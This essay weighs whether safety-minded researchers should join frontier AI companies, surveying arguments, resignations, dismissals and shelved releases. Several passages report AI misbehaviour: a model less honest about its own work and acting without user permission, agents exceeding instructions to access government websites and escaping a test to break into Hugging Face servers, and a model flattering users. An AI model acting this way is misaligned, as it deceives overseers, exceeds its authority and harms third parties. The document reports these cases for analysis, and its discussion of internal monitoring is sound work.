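Rogero replies that companies now hire so selectively that anyone who gets a research job could already do good research elsewhere, and that companies offer new staff little mentoring. This argument is persuasive about technical skill, but less so about knowledge of how the companies make decisions, which is hard to get from outside.

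### Does a careful company improve the whole field?

Some people would join a company they trust even if their job mostly helped it succeed. They hope a careful company at the frontier can set standards for the others, test its models honestly, warn the world about dangers and use its own AI for safety research. It has to keep up with its rivals to do most of this, because governments and competitors listen less to a company that has fallen behind.

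There is some evidence that companies copy one another. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced them. But a policy is easy to copy. It would be much stronger evidence if one company had held back a profitable model and its rivals had done the same.

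Carlsmith lists many useful things a frontier company can do, such as publishing alarming findings and supporting regulation, but he is wary of plans that need Anthropic to do them even when that would cripple its business. This considerably weakens the argument for working there, since the most important step, stopping, may also be the most expensive. He mentions some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. He thinks Anthropic was really reluctant to push it, since the company took costly steps to avoid doing so, but that this reluctance was not permanent.

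Expert 9 considers it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up capabilities so that a friendly developer gets to AGI first. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and he thinks Anthropic's leaders are failing in that duty.

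Soares also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety announced its support on 18 November in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signers include Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI progress, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. But their complaint matters to job applicants, because if a reputation for safety attracts talented people who then make the company more powerful, each careful person who joins adds to the problem.

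Expert 11 thinks the danger depends mostly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI can deal with one another and the public in good faith. They would need enough trust to agree on rules and to stop many smaller developers from doing something rash. On this view, a capabilities job at a large company is worth taking if it lets someone build that trust.

Expert 11 even suggests a threshold, which is that an employee should be able to convince one company, without deception, that a rival is 1% less likely to betray it after getting transformative AI first. Ten percent would be more than enough, while 0.1% might be too little. Expert 11 also thinks that people who can't judge whether they are building trust should stay out of capabilities research, and that someone with an insight that would bring AGI six months closer should probably not tell their employer. But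 nobody can measure trust this precisely, and most engineers never negotiate with a rival. The argument may apply to a few senior or unusually well-connected people, but it is a poor reason for most applicants to join.

### Ten worried people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research considers a much less hopeful case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). In it, a company is rushing and talks about AI risk without taking misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees are very worried about misalignment but have little political influence. They can only make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

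A small group inside a company can gather evidence of danger, add safeguards, and try to make the company's models more trustworthy. The safeguards have to use little computing power, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's total. The company will remove any safeguard that makes other people's work harder, but the group can build something complicated if only its own members have to deal with it. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger this way, and that every major developer should have at least a few.

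What the ten should do depends on how far ahead the careless company is. If it is far ahead, safer companies behind it could concentrate on methods that the ten can import. If several companies are level, the ten should try to prevent a disaster at their own company and leave generally useful research to people elsewhere.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated large companies are. In his experience, almost no useful safeguard leaves everyone else's work unaffected, if only because the safety team has to keep asking people for information. He also doubted the figure for computing power. Ten people are 1% of 1,000 researchers, but a group whose work the company values less would get less than its share, perhaps 0.3%. He thought 0.3% was still enough for useful work, so getting cooperation is the more serious obstacle. His best example of something feasible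 was checking records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, perhaps combined with analysis the company wanted anyway.

Other readers pointed out that the company might keep its teams apart, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or give its most advanced project to a tiny trusted group that uses AI for most of the work. The last option has become more plausible as agents take over more research. Shah also expected ten randomly chosen safety researchers to achieve little, and a defender of the idea agreed that some of them would need unusual political skill.

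Given these objections, the ten could achieve less, but probably still something. But the argument doesn't support taking an ordinary engineering job at a careless company, and one participant said it didn't apply to Anthropic at all. Many people there would already try to introduce reasonable safeguards, so one more person would add much less.

Shlegeris's argument implies that safety researchers are needed most at careless companies, which conflicts with the usual advice. 80,000 Hours says it is much better to work for a company that acknowledges catastrophic risks than for one that doesn't. Both can be right, depending on the job. Someone who installs monitoring does the most good at a company where nobody else would install it, while someone in sales or communications strengthens the whole company and so has much more reason to care how it uses that strength.

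### Can safety research at a company do more harm than good?

80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies speed up progress towards dangerous systems. These include jobs in design, sales, recruitment and operations as well as research. It advises people to avoid them unless they feel extremely positive about the company. In 2024 it considered work on training larger models the most harmful, and work on improving models after pretraining less harmful. That distinction is less useful now that companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining to make models better at reasoning and acting as agents.

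Remmelt Ellen thinks even the safety jobs are harmful. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) gives four reasons:

- Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, so researchers looking for general ways to contain them can't catch up.
- Methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them.
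- Competition changes what companies want. OpenAI went into partnership with Microsoft, for instance, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can then give safety staff work they never signed up for.
- Visible safety work helps companies recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and attract customers.

If Ellen is right that researchers can't catch up, the same research would be futile at a nonprofit. The point about products also applies to anyone who publishes a useful method, since companies can read it. The other two reasons are more specific to working at a company. A little evidence supports the worry about reassignment, as 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for something else.

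Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original 80,000 Hours review, replied that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. Another reader argued that members of an organisation come to share beliefs over time, so the organisation will take the idea that AI could kill everyone more seriously if enough of them argue for it persuasively. This reader would even take a capabilities job, because colleagues may find it harder to dismiss worries about extinction from an engineer than from a safety researcher. The reader also argued that someone else would do the engineering anyway, which is usually only partly true.

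Someone then asked Ellen whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen would welcome employees who got a company to define narrowly what a model is for and where people may use it, as engineers do for other machines, but thought the companies' leaders would never agree to this. Ellen would rather the companies had no safety staff than ceremonial ones, because the public could then see the recklessness plainly. The questioner replied that even powerless safety staff can monitor events, influence the people they have lunch with, and leave a written record of their concerns. Ellen would accept this only if some of them exposed bad practice.

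Ellen is thinking about what a whole community should do. If every organisation that gives career advice refused to recommend frontier companies, those companies would lose standing among idealistic graduates, which no single refusal could achieve. The drawback is that the companies would fill their safety jobs with less worried people, though Ellen says openly that this would be preferable. The position is coherent, but risky if the companies are going to build AGI anyway.

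### How the job can change the person

Expert 4 would not be surprised if someone who feared AI joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, befriended other researchers, came to admire the systems, and ended up believing the risk was overblown. The worry is that they might never have heard an argument for this that would have convinced them when they joined. Researchers call this value drift. Expert 1 has noticed that people at capabilities-focused companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributes much of this to wishful thinking and conformity. Some of it may instead be selection, since people who expect alignment to be easy are more willing to join.

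A company's staff can influence people before they start working there. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls being unsure in 2022 whether to accept a junior job at Anthropic. In a friendly chat, he told one of the founders that governments would act on AI far too late. The founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks that was when he decided to join.

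Money is the most obvious pressure. Frontier companies pay very well, often partly in shares that employees receive only if they stay. Someone with $2 million in shares who recommends a delay that lowers the company's value by 5% loses $100,000. According to Vendrov, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the founders had. Such a pledge removes only part of the conflict of interest, because a donor also wants the shares to be worth a lot.

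When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares, he agreed that they could bias him. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually, partly because he could donate it and partly for his own security and freedom, so he decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later. An Anthropic employee said that wanting to keep colleagues' good opinion was a much stronger pressure than the value of the shares. Others replied that people are poor judges of what influences them. If the employee is right, refusing shares would help less than critics suppose, and the social pressure would be harder to remove.

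Changing one's mind at a company can be reasonable, since a new employee may learn facts that outsiders lack. Carlsmith refuses to promise in advance that he won't move closer to his colleagues' views. Staying outside the companies removes the particular pressure to believe that building AGI is acceptable, though other social pressure remains because people in the safety community also depend on one another for jobs and friendship.

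Staff may also become less free to speak. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish writing about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some informal pressure, and says that if he couldn't write as he wants, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. A less well-known applicant may not be able to negotiate such terms.

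Some Anthropic staff have spoken bluntly about the danger of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that when a colleague resigned in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. It would be hard to call either man complacent or silenced by the company. But both still work there, which suggests that believing in extreme danger may do little to change what a person does.

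Carlsmith worries about how much of the field's talent Anthropic already employs, partly because these people may start to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer. Concentrating talent in one company also leaves the whole field more exposed to that company's mistakes, and governments and nonprofits lose people who might be more useful there.

### Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith's November 2025 essay is the fullest defence of joining a frontier company, partly because he concedes so much. He had spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the danger of AI taking power from humanity. He then joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out Claude's character.

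He begins with the objection that most of the danger seems to come from AI that disobeys its instructions, and that his own job, writing better instructions, won't help with that. He has some sympathy with this, but thinks an obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe if its instructions were flawed, and that many cases will fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience. The document could also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thinks his background in philosophy suits the work.

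He gives a double-digit probability to AI destroying humanity's future, and he believes that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He thinks the best available plan is either to get lucky and find that safety doesn't need rapid scientific advances, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem. The second option means trusting systems that people barely understand to make huge advances very quickly, in a field where some mistakes allow no second attempt. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence justify this risk at present, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. He thinks the only acceptable reason to build it is that someone else otherwise will.

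The reader who saw the essay as a justification for not working at Anthropic also accused Carlsmith of using convoluted arguments to defend a decision he knew was wrong. Readers disagreed with the accusation by 16 votes to 3, though they also voted against the essay itself, by 6 to 3.

The accusation of inconsistency fails because Carlsmith can believe both that a wiser world would forbid Anthropic's work and that, in the actual world, his presence there makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. A person who thinks a war should never have started can still serve in it as a medic. He still needs to show that his own work will do more good than harm, and more good than whatever else he could do.

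The same reader's better objection was that Carlsmith could work against the companies. He writes well and has academic credentials, so he might do more good by campaigning for a treaty to stop everyone from building superintelligence. Carlsmith supports such restraint but doesn't want everyone to work on it, because a pause is mostly useful if people use the time to make AI safe. He also thinks people inside companies can promote restraint, for example by publishing evidence of danger. But he declines to explain how he compared Anthropic with his own alternatives, although he says much of his uncertainty lies there. The essay makes a good case that joining can be reasonable, but it leaves open whether joining was the best choice for him.

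### Which beliefs drive the disagreement

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to refuse a job at a frontier company. For people who think it is more likely, their estimate of the risk does little to determine whether they should take the job. Nolan reports that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger and Carlsmith are at least as worried, and both chose to work at Anthropic.

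Whether a pause is attainable matters more. One reader of Rogero's post thought joining a frontier company was an incredible opportunity and put the chance that the companies solve superintelligence alignment at 20%. Another reader asked the first to suppose that nonprofit researchers would succeed 80% of the time if they had long enough, and that a new employee raises the companies' chance by 0.01 percentage points. Running out of time would then lower the chance of success by 60 percentage points, from 80% to 20%. If the employee's work raised the probability of running out of time by just one in 6,000, the harm would cancel the benefit. But if there is no realistic way to get the extra time, the 80% is irrelevant and even a tiny improvement at the companies is worth having.

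Recent evidence for Carlsmith's claim that insiders can work for restraint is mixed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September chief executives called for a slowdown. Yet OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, has said that if the signs of danger were unclear, his decision to pause would depend on whether regulators and rivals would respond or just laugh and carry on. The letter supports Carlsmith's claim, since a warning from a company's own staff is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that anyone has slowed down.

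People also disagree about how much the companies differ. Imagine a job that makes a careful company 0.1 percentage points more likely to reach AGI before a careless one, and suppose that each month by which AGI comes sooner adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The job then does more good than harm only if it brings AGI closer by less than the time shown here:

| How much lower the risk is if the careful company is first | Acceleration that cancels the benefit |
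|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | None |
| 5 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | About 7 hours |
| 30 | About 22 hours |

In the earlier example, 1,000 researchers together bring AGI a year closer, so each one brings it almost nine hours closer. With these invented figures, an ordinary capabilities job at the careful company does harm if that company's lead over the careless one reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, and does good if it reduces the risk by 30. A safety researcher can also reduce the risk directly, so a safety job can be worthwhile even if the companies are equally dangerous.

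How much the companies differ depends partly on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder. A careful company would then fail almost as often as a careless one. Competition could also make the companies more alike. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's worst partly by luck. Benton joined METR, which examines several companies and doesn't need any one of them to win.

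## What has happened to safety researchers inside frontier companies?

Safety researchers at frontier companies have had some influence over which models their employers release, but much less over how fast the companies build new ones. Their clearest success came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved a finished model because it did poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI's superalignment team was their clearest failure. It lasted ten months and apparently never got most of the computing power the company had promised it. Much of what happened is still not public, and both companies and former staff have reasons to tell it selectively.

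### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI created the superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, one of the researchers who developed RLHF.

OpenAI said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the company kept buying more. If it had set aside a fifth of its 2023 machines for all four years while its total computing power doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

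Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it even the 20%. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

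Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and said that spreading its members across other research groups would help the company reach its safety goals. That could help, since a safety team that works apart from everyone else may struggle to get their cooperation. But dissolving the team also removed the one group that could complain about not getting its 20%. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor, to do similar research.

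Sutskever's formal power as a director had not helped him much either. In November 2023 he and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. A law firm that reviewed the episode attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety, so it is a poor test of what safety staff can do. It does show that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive can still be unable to keep him out if the staff side with him.

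### Promises not to criticise

In the same month as the resignations, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

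Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

Anthropic had used a milder version. After Oliver Habryka raised the subject on LessWrong in 2024, one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that its severance agreements had routinely included promises not to disparage the company. He said Anthropic had never tied these promises to shares, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

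Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left either company before mid-2024 is hardly evidence that they were satisfied.

### A finished model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised concerns during internal testing because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

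On 28 September Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's newest model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that the pause came after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

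This is the best recent evidence that safety work can stop a release. The model failed its alignment tests, and the company gave up a product it had already built. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, because other measurements looked good. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users so much. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

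Still, the company had other reasons to do what the safety staff wanted. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or oversteps its instructions. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after a summer of incidents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A model that customers loved and safety staff thought dangerous would be a harder test.

The decision to shelve the model probably did little to slow AI development. Shelving a model protects the public from that model, but the company keeps whatever it learned from building it. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

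### Three dismissals

Three days after OpenAI shelved the model, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collects the first accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated its procedures for handling sensitive information. The Journal reported an allegation that they had shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation, but OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

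The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and that the company defended the dismissals on 9 October. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from what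 he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The two accounts can be largely compatible, because a researcher who helps an outside investigator may break a confidentiality rule while doing exactly what the investigation needs. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but whether the researchers or the rule were at fault here depends on what the researchers shared, which OpenAI has not made public.

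OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, for alleged leaking. He said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He also said the company had resented a memo he sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In both cases, safety researchers thought that consulting outsiders was part of their work, and their employer disagreed about the limits, though two cases don't establish a pattern.

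Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at the company. This may be the most damaging effect, because an employee who isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator now has a good reason to say less, even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers. Their letter also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. In November OpenAI announced four such arrangements, including one with METR, so it still accepted contact with evaluators but wanted to control it.

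### Anthropic's promises to hold back

Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude model in 2022, but its reluctance to push the frontier didn't last. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised that the model beat its rivals, including GPT-4, on most common benchmarks.

In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody. The new policy relies more on publishing regular reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

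Kaplan's argument is serious, and people who think a careful company should stay in front will find it convincing. But the same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company withdrew the promise before it was tested. Someone who had joined partly because of it could argue against the change or leave, but couldn't prevent it.

The change is one of three charges against Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports the other two charges, that the company warns about AI that improves itself while presenting this to investors as a core advantage, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and appeared a day before the company's shares began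 trading.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the case for the company's approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being a fixed probability. Many of his critics would agree with this, but their best reply is that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back.

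### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had worked on making models more capable, not on safety. He had spent three years on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI. He said he was leaving the industry and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports him saying that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would be as responsible.

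Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors but worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later, a narrower complaint than the headlines suggested. HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026) adds that the company's reputation for safety had attracted him and that he thought its safety work was sincere. This fits the worry that such a reputation also attracts talented people whose job is to advance capabilities.

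He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have seen there. But he left two months before he would have received any of its shares, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, so any fall in the value of AI companies would cost him money. It is hard to see money as his motive for the warning.

Unusually, Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon, and Joe Benton, then still at Anthropic, called his account broadly accurate, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Anthropic's official statement said only that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

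The day before, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that AI companies must advance capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. As paddo points out, Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but proposed different remedies. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and that private companies should not be making this decision. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training and left Anthropic to choose its own pace.

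In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) notes that only the first of the three steps in Anthropic's plan was a commitment, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two were requests to everyone else. Anthropic kept the commitment in October by letting METR in. Dario Amodei's November essay went further and proposed principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a speed limit on self-improving AI among these principles, but complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it.

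The timing suggests that Coxon did not cause all of this. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings a few days before he resigned. The plan to bring in evaluators and the long essay explaining it probably took more than four days to prepare. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but paddo says he was already drafting one. Coxon may have made these steps more prominent without causing any of them.

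Coxon got more attention than anyone who had resigned before him. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, while Leike's resignation had reached 6 million and that of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million. paddo thinks the difference came from the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon wrote. That is plausible, though the summer's hacking incidents had already alarmed people, and the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. If paddo is right, the people who stayed had influence too, because an outsider could not have confirmed the story. But their influence was over public opinion, and neither company stopped building more powerful models.

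### Why departures are hard to interpret

People who resign in protest explain why in public, while those who persuade a manager to delay a model usually say nothing publicly. Resignation counts can therefore be misleading, even for comparing companies.

Suppose safety staff at each of two companies ask for 100 delays over several years. At the first company they get 60, and one refusal in 20 leads to a public resignation. At the second they get 10, but departing staff have promised not to criticise the company, so only one refusal in 45 leads to a public resignation. Outsiders see two resignations at each company and can't tell that safety staff won six times as many delays at the first.

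Asking the people who remain can also mislead, because critics may have left. If 50 people on a team of 100 think their employer is reckless and 20 of those 50 leave, the share who think so falls to about 38% without anybody changing their mind. Dismissed researchers are even less typical, and both they and the company have reason to describe their own conduct favourably. The company may also have legal grounds for saying little.

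We also can't observe how the same company would have acted without its safety staff. Even with no alignment researchers, OpenAI might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra once early customers complained. More likely, it would have released the model and discovered the problem afterwards, as it did with GPT-4o. In that case, the researchers helped by finding the problem sooner, which was useful with this model and could matter far more with a more dangerous one.

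### Counts, grades and signatures

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That would be a severe loss, but the estimate is one former employee's count and depends on whose work he included. Like the other broader figures, it doesn't measure influence directly.

In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire looked at staff of every kind and found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. This suggests that people preferred working at Anthropic, but growth, pay and the prospect of valuable shares could explain much of the difference.

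Outside experts have also graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute is not neutral, since its chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic, but Anthropic had received its highest score. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish about their policies, and safety staff may have had no part in a good policy.

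The largest expression of employees' views is the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signers chose to sign, so it can't show what the typical employee thinks. They also include Kaplan and Pachocki, who help run the companies concerned. The letter asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It doesn't ask any employer to slow down alone, and explains that each company is under intense pressure not to.

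Companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how often their safety staff asked them to delay or change a model, and what happened each time. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be well placed to check the figures.

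## How can a researcher judge a particular project or job?

A project that advances capabilities may still do more good than harm. To judge whether it does, a researcher can ask whether it removes an obstacle to AGI, what it does for alignment, and who will use the results. Expert 6 in the anonymous 80,000 Hours collection suggests six questions along these lines. The answers can help a researcher see which of their beliefs the decision depends on, though they don't add up to a score. The same questions apply to jobs, but someone choosing a job should also ask what the employer will let them see and publish.

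### Six questions about capabilities work

Expert 6 thinks people are right, on average, to say that capabilities work is bad because it brings AGI closer, but finds this so oversimplified that it is barely useful.

The most direct question is how the work affects AGI timelines. Expert 6 uses the term "AGI-bottleneck work" for work that makes progress on a plausible obstacle to AGI. The biggest category is making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. Examples are better network designs, hardware and optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters), and faster but less precise arithmetic. Such work has less effect if it suits only today's chips and models, or if other people are already doing something very similar. Expert 6 doesn't count most academic machine learning as AGI-bottleneck work, because it has other goals.

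That list should probably be updated to include work that makes training on reinforcement learning environments more effective. An environment is a task that a model can practise on, with a way of scoring each attempt. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe these environments as central to how frontier companies now train their models.

Expert 6 also asks how other people will react. A project may persuade them to do more bottleneck work or to spend more on training large models. It may instead attract people to alignment, and this can depend on how the researcher presents the project.

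One argument for capabilities work is that it can make AI advance less abruptly near AGI. Suppose AGI requires a training run that costs $100 billion, and models costing at least $10 billion are similar enough to AGI to be worth studying. If spending on the largest run doubles every year, researchers get a little over three years with such models before AGI. If companies hold back and then raise spending tenfold in one year, researchers get only one year. Expert 6 calls the unused ability to spend more a "spending overhang", and thinks that spending more now could reduce it. But higher spending also leads to some bottleneck work, and much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models.

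Some capabilities work makes models more useful without making them more likely to be dangerously misaligned. Expert 6's example is aligning a language model, which hardly improves its understanding of the world. Many researchers see that understanding as a main source of the danger. Useful models can help people do alignment research and defend themselves against misaligned models. This argument is less convincing now that companies also use post-training to make models better agents.

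A project may also make new alignment research possible. Debate, for example, needs models that can argue well. Expert 2 in the same collection thinks work on "amplification", in which people use AI assistants to help them supervise a stronger system, is worth doing even though it is closely tied to capabilities. Expert 2 isn't highly confident of this, but thinks a complete solution to alignment has to include such work. But researchers can claim this benefit for almost any project, since any more capable model might help with alignment research. The claim is more believable if they can name an experiment that current models are too weak for.

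Finally, Expert 6 asks how people will use the work and who will hear about it. Keeping it private or restricting its use can reduce the harm, perhaps to nothing, but such precautions can fail and may also reduce the benefit to alignment.

### Expert 6's advice for each kind of work

Expert 6 advises people to avoid AGI-bottleneck work unless it clearly helps alignment or they have taken careful precautions. Learning a lot or helping one's career isn't a good enough reason.

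If a project aims at alignment but also affects a bottleneck, Expert 6 recommends discussing it with other people before starting. Expert 6 expects that most of these discussions will favour going ahead, because many projects already pursue training efficiency directly and one with a different aim adds little to them. Expert 7 is more sceptical by default, but agrees that a big enough benefit can justify some capabilities research.

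Projects that have little to do with AGI, such as machine learning theory or using AI on a practical problem, need less scrutiny. They probably mainly affect the practical problem and the researcher's own career. Expert 6 tells students "don't sweat it", because the vast majority of student projects don't matter much. Students should usually choose the project that will teach them the most.

This is good advice for typical projects, but it is less reliable for the rare project that turns out to matter a great deal, because researchers often can't identify that project in advance. A student who gets a surprising result should therefore go through the questions again.

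### How do workplaces compare?

The main differences between employers in late 2026 are:

| Workplace | Access to models | Freedom to publish | Likely effect on capabilities | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | The best, including unreleased models, though not for every employee | The company decides | Large for most jobs, smaller for safety and security jobs | Low, since staff often own shares |
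| Government institute | Early versions of some models, by agreement with companies | Depends on those agreements and on the government | Small | High from companies, lower from politicians |
| Nonprofit evaluator or research group | From public models only to access like an employee's | High for conclusions; companies may redact evidence | Small, unless it supplies training material or efficiency gains | High if it takes no company money, but companies can still refuse access |
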